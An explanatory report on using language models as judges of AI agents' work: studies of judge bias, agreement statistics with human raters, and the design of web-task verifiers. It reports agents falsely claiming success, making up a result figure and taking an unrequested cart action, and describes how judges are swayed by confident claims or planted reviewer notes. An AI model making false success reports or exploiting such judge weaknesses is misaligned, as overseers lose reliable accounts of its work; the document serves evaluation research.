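An agent's confident claim of success, such as "Your refund has been processed," can bias a judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, such language raised judges' completion ratings by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. The study tested five judges on about 300 τ²-bench trials. It tried giving them a checklist, having them review the transcript turn by turn, removing the closing message, removing everything the agent had said, and supplying the full task specification. No combination separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65.

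A much simpler program that learned from the wording of labelled transcripts reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It needs labelled failures from the same kind of work, but it takes little compute, so it can be used to select suspicious trials for a person to review. The judges in this study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old and had no tools, so a current judge that can query the database may do much better.

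But tools don't protect a judge from every misleading claim. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools for checking agents' work on five sets of tasks, including parts of AJ-Bench. The judges first graded each trial three times, and the majority verdict counted. They then graded it three more times with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the trial and reached the opposite conclusion. This claim overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

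In one case, both versions of the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but the version with the note still graded the trial as a failure. Brown and colleagues had another model compare the paired transcripts. For the two Claude judges, it classed 67 to 75% of the harmful reversals as cases in which the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Smaller judges also invented supporting evidence or stopped investigating too early. Claude judges that took more steps to check the outcome were more likely to defer to the note.

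These notes came from a supposed reviewer rather than the agent. They had about half as much effect when they appeared mid-transcript as one of the agent's messages, which is closer to where an agent's own claims would appear. A note that asserted a fault had far more influence than one that asked the judge to check for it, and "definitely" had more influence than "might". Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

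Simple countermeasures reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. They also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake. The safest course is to keep earlier verdicts out of the prompt. If the judge needs to know about a suspected fault, the evaluator can phrase it as something to check.

### Credit for unfinished work

Judges are often too generous when an agent has done most of a task. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers and phones, accepting an incomplete task made up two thirds of all errors and was every judge's most common error. False passes outnumbered false fails by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Zhu's experiment with science answers showed the same leniency.

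One possible cause is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores on individual criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for it in 12 judges that scored essays on several traits. It measured how strongly the scores for different traits correlated after adjusting for each essay's overall quality. The judges showed a halo effect, but on the two sets of essays with directly comparable human scores, no judge showed a stronger one than the more susceptible of the two human raters. The size of the effect depended heavily on the statistical method.

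Grading each criterion in a separate call should limit the halo effect, and Anthropic and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) both favour it. The case for separate calls rests largely on older research on human raters. Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed slightly more self-preference when they saw one criterion at a time. Separate calls also cost more, because the judge has to reread the transcript for each one. They are easiest to justify for a few important criteria.

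Better rubrics help, though the measured gains are small. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared specially constructed rubrics with a generic judge on 62 trials from τ-bench. False passes fell from nine to six, while false fails stayed at eight. On 47 failed trials from WebShop, a shopping test, false passes fell only from 23 to 22. *OSReward* suggests telling the judge to verify that the task is complete, but does not test this. There is reason to doubt it would help, because checklists failed to expose false successes in τ²-bench.

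An "Unknown" option helps only if the judge can detect its own uncertainty. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, every model averaged more than 95% confidence in its yes-or-no verdicts, including the wrong ones. An evaluator can instead infer uncertainty from the scores. Bodhwani and colleagues did not rank two agents when the gap between their scores was small enough to be random variation. Among the close pairs that they still ranked, the error rate fell from 31% to about 15%. The unranked pairs need another method, such as a code-based check or a human reviewer.

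Requiring evidence before the verdict is sensible because a person can then check the quotation or tool result that the judge relied on. Microsoft says its judge became more consistent once it only had to return verdicts and evidence, but that change also removed arithmetic from the judge's task. A judge can cite evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion, as in the cases of the duplicate files and the 200 database rows.

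### Missing domain knowledge

A judge can't recognise a mistake if it doesn't know what correct work looks like. In one AJ-Bench trial, the agent had to repair a program for analysing three-dimensional scenes. One layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent changed something unrelated. The judge read hundreds of lines and studied that change at length, but never examined the faulty layer.

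Microsoft warns that a judge is especially likely to miss an agent's mistakes when both are language models, because they tend to have the same gaps. If neither was trained on a company's new software library, the agent will use it incorrectly and the judge will approve the result. A judge from another model family may not help, since the information may be missing from every model's training data. A rubric drafted by a language model can have the same gap. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* found a similar problem outside software. Judges' grades differed systematically from those of human specialists on criteria that relied on unstated cultural knowledge.

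No study here measures how many wrong verdicts come from missing knowledge alone, since the same error can look like careless reading or poor reasoning. The best countermeasure is to put the knowledge into the criterion. For example, a criterion can list the required library calls and their order, so the judge doesn't have to guess what "uses the library correctly" means. Microsoft reports that a small model given such detailed criteria can match a leading model given vague ones, which fits the exam results. A reference answer, where one exists, can also supply the knowledge.

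Rewriting the criterion doesn't help when the judge lacks a skill rather than knowledge. Microsoft wanted to know whether agents had used a recent version of a library, but its small judge could not reliably compare version numbers, however the team worded the instruction. The team then had the judge identify the installed version and used a program to compare it with the latest one.

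## How is a judge's agreement with human raters measured?

Evaluators usually measure a judge's errors with a validation study, in which people and the judge grade the same trials separately and the evaluators compare their verdicts. They can't look up the size of the errors because it depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of work.

### Designing a validation study

Suppose an airline wants a judge to decide whether its customer service agent handled each conversation correctly. The airline first has to choose which trials people will label. These should come from the work the judge will grade and cover every agent and type of request, because a judge may be accurate on refunds but not on cancellations. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, sampled 320 responses this way, across models, tasks and types of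 challenge.

Human raters should not see the judge's verdicts, because they may go along with them. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators looked at a model's labels for the emotions in 40 passages and corrected those they disagreed with. Their agreement with the model was between 70 and 80%, but this doesn't show how often people would have chosen the same labels on their own. The researchers then tried hiding the model's answers from the annotators, but went back to corrections for another 160 passages. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), neither annotator could see the other's labels or the judge's.

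*Tiny Moves* also gave its annotators the exact prompt that the judge received. This is the right way to test whether the judge reads the evidence as a person would. To test whether the verdicts are correct, annotators need more information, such as the airline's policy and the final database, even if the judge never sees it. Im's judge passed the forbidden cancellation without seeing the policy. A person without the policy might have passed it too, and the two would have agreed on a wrong verdict.

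At least two people should label each trial independently, because you can't measure how much people differ from one person's labels. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, had six annotators label 30 responses each, so that two people labelled each of 90 responses. The evaluator should compute the raters' agreement before they discuss anything. The next step is adjudication, in which the raters talk through their disagreements or a third expert settles them, to produce one reference label per trial.

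The rule for combining annotators' labels affects the measured agreement. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only if both annotators had flagged it. If one annotator missed a real error, the reference labels omit it, and a judge that caught it is marked wrong. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, recommends keeping the vote counts so evaluators can see whether the judge fails on clear cases or only on contested ones.

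Disagreements often reveal a vague rubric or a gap in the judge's prompt, which the evaluator can fix. But a prompt revised to match one set of labels will usually match those labels better than new ones. The evaluator should therefore use some trials to revise the prompt and others to measure agreement. All trials of the same task belong in the same group, because they are not independent.

Arize suggests using 30 to 50 trials, with several labels each, to revise the rubric. For the final measurement, raw agreement has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points either way with 100 independent trials, and about 5 with 400. Failures are usually rarer than successes. If 5% of trials fail, a sample of 200 contains about ten failures.

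### A worked table of 100 trials

Suppose the airline's judge and the adjudicated human labels compare as follows on 100 held-out trials:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of trials on which the judge and the human give the same verdict, which is (76 + 6)/100, or 82%. Most of this agreement is on trials where the agent succeeded, and a judge that passed every trial without reading it would still agree with the human on 80%.

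Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own pass rate but gave out its verdicts at random. The judge passes 90% of trials and the human 80%. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of trials and both would fail 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.74. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.82 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0.31$$

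There were 26 percentage points of agreement to gain above chance, and the judge gained 8 of them.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. If $q$ is the average of the two pass rates, here 0.85, then

$$p_e = 2q(1-q) = 0.255 \qquad\qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.82 - 0.255}{1 - 0.255} = 0.76$$

Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 to deal with the "kappa paradox", in which almost every case falls into one category and kappa is therefore low even though the raters nearly always agree. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives an example from psychiatry. Two clinicians assessed 19 patients for antisocial personality disorder and agreed on 17, which gave a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.87. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, recommends AC1.

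Raw agreement, kappa and AC1 stay the same if the two raters are swapped. Error rates are calculated by taking the human label as correct. The human passed 80 trials, of which the judge passed 76 (95%) and failed 4. The human failed 20, of which the judge failed 6 (30%) and passed 14. Of these measures, only the two rates show that the judge is lenient. If the 14 and the 4 were swapped, kappa would still be 0.31, but the judge would be too strict, passing 84% of the trials the human passed and failing 60% of those the human failed.

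The next table compares this judge with one that passes everything.

| Measure | Question it answers | Worked judge | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do the judge and the human give the same verdict? | 82% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance, given each rater's own pass rate? | 0.31 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | How far does it exceed chance, by an estimate that stays low when one verdict dominates? | 0.76 | 0.76 |
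| Successes passed | How often does good work get through? | 95% | 100% |
| Failures caught | How often does the judge stop bad work? | 30% | 0% |

AC1 is the same for both judges, so it is a poor guide to whether a judge can recognise failure. Kappa is correctly zero for the judge that passes everything, but it is still subject to the paradox. For example, a better judge might pass 90% of successes and catch 90% of failures. Its kappa would be 0.80 if half of all trials were failures but 0.43 if only 5% were, although the judge would be no worse at recognising either outcome. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that the effect becomes noticeable once one category makes up more than about 60% of cases, which is common for agents that usually succeed. Kappas from different sets of trials are therefore hard to compare.

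Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged that the bands are arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The scale doesn't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Someone who applied it to AC1 anyway would call the pass-everything judge's agreement "substantial".

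The 30% catch rate in the worked example is based on only 20 failures, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 15% to 52%. The airline could narrow this interval by having people label extra trials that the judge failed, since these contain a higher proportion of real failures, but it would then have to weight the results. Suppose the judge has graded 1,000 trials with the same error rates, passing 900 and failing 100, and people label 50 from each group. They would find about 30 failures that the judge caught and 8 that it missed, an unweighted catch rate of 79%. But each labelled pass represents 18 trials and each labelled fail only two, so the weighted rate is about 30%.

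### Precision, recall and F1

Many papers describe a judge's errors with terms used for classifiers. The evaluator must first name one verdict as the "positive" class, the one the judge is supposed to detect. For a judge that looks for failures, recall is the share of real failures that it catches, and precision is the share of its fail verdicts that are correct. F1, which Shi and colleagues reported for judges with tools, is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum.

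In the worked table, the judge marked ten trials as failures and was right about six. With failure as the positive class, its precision is therefore 60%, its recall is 30% and its F1 is 0.40. With success as the positive class, precision is 76/90, or 84%, recall is 95% and F1 is 0.89. The judge that passes everything also has an F1 of 0.89 for successes, but its F1 for failures is 0. An F1 score therefore means little unless the evaluator says which verdict counts as positive.

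Precision also depends on how common failures are. When half of all trials are failures, 90% of the better judge's fail verdicts are right, but when only 5% of trials are failures, that share drops to 32%, because there are far more successes that the judge can mistake for failures. An evaluator who tests a judge on a set with extra failures will therefore overestimate its precision in everyday use.

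Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators who want to compare AI models should choose a judge by its balanced accuracy rather than by F1 or kappa. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two correct rates, so the judge in the worked example scores (95% + 30%)/2, or 62.5%. A judge that guesses or passes everything scores 50%, and the score doesn't depend on how common failures are.

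Their reasoning starts from Youden's J, a related quantity equal to the sum of the two rates minus 1. For the example judge, J is 0.95 + 0.30 − 1, or 0.25. If the true success rates of two agents differ by 20 percentage points, the difference measured with this judge will average 0.25 × 20, or 5 points, which random variation can easily hide. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both agents, so it doesn't hold for a judge that favours its own model family.

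In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one. The first judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge scores higher on F1 and raw accuracy, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy. The first is better for comparing models, but a team that has to check every alarm by hand may reasonably prefer the second.

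### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman and colleagues computed raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges on three sets of paired answers. They conclude that raw agreement, which they call exact match, overstates how well every judge distinguishes better answers from worse ones. The table gives their results for four judges. As in JudgeBench, each pair in RewardBench has one answer already marked as better.

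| Judge | MT-Bench: exact match | Kappa | JudgeBench: exact match | Kappa | RewardBench: exact match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 | 94% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 | 94% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 | 89% | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.29 | 83% | 0.62 |

The clearest case is JudgeBench, where random guessing would match half of the labels. Llama's 66% agreement is therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect, which is consistent with its kappa of 0.28.

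On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa (multiplied by 100) for every judge. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. With three possible verdicts, including a tie, random agreement should be about one third, and an exact match of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78 rather than 0.49. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which exact match excludes and kappa appears to include. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, they found 66% agreement for GPT-4, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance level, close to the 2026 figures. An evaluator who reads "85% agreement" needs to know which cases were excluded and how much agreement random guessing would produce.

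The judges' ranking also depended on the test set. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. Another reason is that MT-Bench records preferences, while JudgeBench records correctness.

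Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main measure and testing a judge on at least two sets, one of each type. They turned off or limited reasoning in several models to keep the comparison even, so those models might do better in normal use. None of the three sets contains agent transcripts, and the unstable rankings are a good reason not to choose a judge for agents based on these results.

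### Measures for scores and rankings

If a judge gives grades from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa counts a 4 instead of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 instead of a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger misses more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items to which the human gave grade *i* and the judge grade *j*, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a miss of one grade counts 1 and a miss of four grades counts 16. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had a judge grade the structure of proposed laws on a five-level scale. The judge gave the same grade as the experts for 66.7% of items, but weighted kappa was 0.84 because most misses were small. The exact grades still matter if an evaluator plans to fail everything below a 4, because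 a miss of one grade can then change the verdict.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with categories, ordered grades or numbers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For the worked table, $D_o$ is 0.18 and $D_e$ is 0.256, so alpha is 0.30, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is most useful when different people label different trials, as often happens in large studies.

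The intraclass correlation, which can measure an agent's consistency over repeated trials, also suits numerical scores from several raters. It is then the share of the variation that comes from the items rather than from the raters. Researchers report it either for a single rater or for the average of several, and the second figure is always higher when raters agree at all. If the value for one rater is $r$, the value for the average of *k* raters is

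$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the intraclass correlation for their average rating was 0.996. These raters agreed closely, with a typical correlation of 0.967 between any two of them. But nine raters with a single-rater value of only 0.5 would still reach 0.90 for their average, so readers should check whether a high intraclass correlation describes a single rater or the average.

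Ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones, not whether they are the same. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. Such a judge could pick out the better answers but would fail many that people would pass.

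Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Kendall's tau, for example, is the number of pairs that the judge and the human put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge ranks four agents as the human does but swaps two neighbours, five of the six pairs are in the same order, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Rank correlation suits someone who only wants to know which agent is best. It doesn't measure how often that agent succeeds, since a judge that adds two points to every score still has a tau of 1.

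### Agreement between humans as the benchmark

Evaluators compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, on the same trials and with the same statistic, because a kappa of 0.55 would be poor where people agree almost perfectly but respectable where they often differ. *EUDAIMONIA* reports a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and individual annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. Han and colleagues had three experts score 1,994 responses to questions with known answers, and found an average kappa of 0.80 between the experts. Of the 54 judges they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, but only 27 of those 36 agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, or more closely.

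A judge can agree with human raters more often than the raters agree with each other. Suppose two people each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 81% of trials and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree with each other on 82%. A judge that is always right would agree with each of them on 90%.

A majority vote of three such people would be right on 97% of trials, so the perfect judge would agree with it even more often. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that replacing individual annotators with their majority vote raised the models' Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average, although the models' labels had not changed. Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two individuals is therefore misleading, because it favors the judge.

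A judge can agree with a human about as well as two humans agree with each other and still often miss the labels that both humans chose. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used a four-way label for what happened to a chatbot's original claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans. But on the items where both humans chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it evidently had trouble with many items that the humans did not. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim, the match rate rose to 85.2%.

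Agreement can also vary between the criteria of a rubric, which a single overall figure doesn't show. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a panel of three judges graded chatbots' replies to users with signs of psychosis. The panel's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. An evaluator could use the panel for the criteria with high agreement and have people grade the rest.

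Sometimes the judge and the human disagree because they interpret a rule differently. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared a judge's labels with a human's for 521 parts of academic references and found a kappa of 0.67. Much of the disagreement came from two fields, and kappa was 0.84 without them. In one of these, the type of publication, the judge marked every mismatch as wrong, whereas the human counted related types as a partial match. A sentence in the rubric could probably have clarified how to label both fields.

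### Several defensible answers

Some disagreements have no such cause. A correct but brief explanation of a refusal could reasonably pass or fail the criterion "explained clearly". If the rating form allows only one verdict, most people may choose "pass" while the judge chooses "fail". The study then records an error, even though the people and the judge assess the reply in the same way. A judge can also get credit for choosing the same label as the people for a different reason.

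*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen by their agreement with single forced labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings. Fuller ratings take more of the raters' time. A more precise criterion can reduce how often several labels are reasonable for the same item. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a vague one.

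People can also disagree because they belong to groups with different views, for example about what counts as rude. A majority vote then removes the smaller group's view from the reference labels, and a judge whose ratings match that group's will look inaccurate. Whether that matters depends on whose opinion the evaluator wants the judge to predict.

### Expert and crowd labels

The raters' expertise matters for the same reason. A judge that agrees with crowd workers about a legal memo may only be making the same mistakes. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) had specialists and language models compare answers to questions from the specialists' own fields, and found that their agreement varied by field and type of task. The models it tested are old, but the design remains useful because the specialists and the models both explained their choices,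 so the researchers could see what the models had overlooked.

Experts cost more than trained non-experts, so a common compromise is to have experts write the rubric, label a small sample and settle disputes, while non-experts label the rest. This works only if the evaluator first checks that the non-experts agree with the experts on the sample.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

None of these statistics has a set threshold at which a judge is good enough to replace human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can replace them. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

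The test sets aside one annotator at a time. For each item, it measures how well the judge matches the remaining annotators and how well the absent annotator does. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent annotator, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. (Ties count towards both.) The judge beats that annotator if, by a statistical test,

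$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. A judge that beats at least half of the annotators passes.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 against crowd workers and 0.2 against experts, because experts cost more. The larger allowance makes sense if cost is the main concern, but companies often hire experts because mistakes are expensive, and then it is hard to defend. The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With a basic prompt, none passed on the MT-Bench judgments.

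*LEXam* (2025), a set of law exam questions, applied the test with no allowance. It compared its judge, a combination of several models, with three legal experts on 50 answers. Each expert was left out in turn, and the judge was closer than that expert to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. It therefore beat all three, even though the experts' weighted kappa with each other was only 0.49. This is possible because the test rewards predicting the other annotators' scores. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label or the average score. A judge that gives moderate scores can therefore beat experts who each mark in their own way, without having more legal knowledge than they do.

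The test also requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in large studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The judge passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, that the replacement increases disagreement by more than a tenth. For example, if human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

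Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and about 100 items were often enough to determine whether a judge passed. Results varied widely by task, with every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness. When each judge could use whichever prompt worked best, the number of passes rose to 95. That figure probably overstates how often judges would pass in practice, because the researchers chose the best prompt using the same items they tested it on.

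One of the sets, CIFAR-10H, has known correct labels for its images, so the researchers could check whether passing corresponded to accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

A pass means very little when the human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, though never when it was above. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their sets of human preferences between AI outputs fell below that threshold. Neither test can detect a mistake that the annotators and the judge share, such as believing an agent's false report that it had issued a refund.

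## How closely do judges match humans on web, phone and desktop tasks?

In published tests on web, phone and desktop tasks, Cohen's kappa between LLM judges and people ranges from 0.13 to 0.94. Differences in how people labelled the trials and in what the judges could see explain much of that range. The transcripts consist mostly of screenshots, often dozens of them, and the detail that decides success may appear in only one. On a public website, the evaluator usually can't check the database, so the judge has to rely on the screenshots, the agent's actions and its final answer.

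### How the Universal Verifier works

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, an LLM judge for web tasks, built mainly at Microsoft Research. It works in stages because a single prompt with every screenshot makes the model search for a few relevant details among many irrelevant ones, while a prompt with only the last few screenshots leaves out what happened earlier.

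A model first writes a rubric from the task, without seeing the transcript. In early versions, a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the trial, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. For example, one task is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. Its rubric has three criteria: identify the product, find it on Amazon, and proceed with the purchase up to the last step before committing the user's money.

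Some early rubrics also contained requirements that the user never stated. In one task, the agent had to find a concert and then look up songs by the performers. The old rubric also required ticket information and web links, so an agent that had done the work scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under the revised rubric it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Other rubrics penalised one mistake several times. One agent, asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The Universal Verifier takes off points for the wrong name, but not again for looking up that person's net worth. Criteria can also be conditional, so the price of a window seat counts only if the flight exists. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the gain in kappa during development.

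Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. An early screenshot that settles one criterion is therefore kept even if it is irrelevant to the others. The judge then applies the rubric twice, once using only the agent's actions and text and once with the selected screenshots. A difference between the two results can reveal a claim that the agent made up, and when a claim conflicts with a screenshot, the judge follows the screenshot. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had opened was 2.8%.

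No rubric can list every way an agent can go wrong, so a separate pass checks for changes the user didn't request. One agent only had to compare two shops' delivery times for a car part, but it also added the part to the cart.

The judge finally gives two scores. The process score is

$$\text{process score} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on those criteria}}$$

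and the outcome is a pass or a fail, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything right and reports the problem, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. An unrequested purchase almost always fails the outcome but costs only part of the process score.

All this takes many calls. A transcript with 47 screenshots and a three-criterion rubric needed 65.

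### Results on two sets of web trials

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges. The judge from WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, reads the screenshots (by default, at most the last 30) and the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, then reads the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. WebJudge leaves out the final answer because the agent may have invented it.

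The human labels form a test set called CUAVerifierBench. In-house annotators labelled 140 trials from one set of web tasks. Outside annotators, hired through the company Browserbase, labelled 106 trials from another set. Two of them labelled each trial, and a third broke ties. Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, was the agent in every trial. The table gives kappa and the false-pass and false-fail rates for outcomes.

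| Judge | Model | Kappa (140 trials) | False passes | False fails | Kappa (106 trials) | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

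The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed trial, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones. That suits an evaluator who needs to trust each pass, but it understates how often agents succeed. On 594 of WebVoyager's tasks, the Universal Verifier passed 37.9% of Fara-7B's trials, while WebVoyager's own judge passed 74.6%. The true completion rate is probably between the two.

The 0.64 may be too high, because the designers chose between versions of the judge by testing them on the same 140 trials. Over 32 experiments, they raised kappa from near zero to about 0.7. The published rates also imply that the set contains only 59 failures, so even a judge that passed none of them could have an underlying false-pass rate of up to about 6%.

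They also had Claude Code try to design the prompts itself. With only the general principles and no existing prompts, it reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day, whereas the human expert had taken three weeks. Starting from the expert's best prompts, it found further gains. Its most useful change was to give the outcome step the rubric score. If a trial had earned at least 95% of the points, the judge had to name a specific critical problem before failing it. Small gains like these are hard to verify, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with unchanged prompts.

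### A stronger model in an older design

Replacing the older judges' models with GPT-5.2 cut false passes and raised false fails in every comparison, partly because GPT-5.2 is a strict grader. Rosset and colleagues tested seven models inside the Universal Verifier, each scoring the same rubrics for the 140 trials. GPT-5.2 had no false passes but the most false fails, at 28%, while GPT-5.1 had 12% false passes and 14% false fails.

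The older designs probably add to the problem because they leave out evidence. WebVoyager's judge never receives the actions, and WebJudge never receives the final answer. A lenient model may treat the missing part as fine, while a strict one fails the trial for lack of proof. The study didn't test this explanation directly.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from its model, but their figures only partly support this. On the 106 trials, the newer model alone raised the kappa of WebVoyager's judge from 0.13 to 0.36, about halfway to the Universal Verifier's 0.58. WebJudge gained much less on those trials, and it got worse on the 140 trials.

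The older judges had agreed well with people in their own validation studies. WebVoyager's judge, then running on GPT-4V, agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. A later study found 85.7% agreement for WebJudge and 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. Those studies used other agents and labelling rules, and their results evidently did not carry over.

### Before and after the annotators saw the verdict

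The 0.58 on the second set needs careful reading because the table's figures for the 106 trials use labels that annotators gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasons. The annotators first labelled each trial using the task, the unscored rubric and the transcript. They then saw the verifier's output and said whether they agreed with it.

Kappa between the Universal Verifier and the annotators' first, independent labels was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the trials that the annotators had passed. The annotators then changed 34 outcome labels (16.6%), and 31 of those changes turned a pass into a fail, matching the verifier's verdict. Kappa with the second set of labels was 0.63. (The 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier.)

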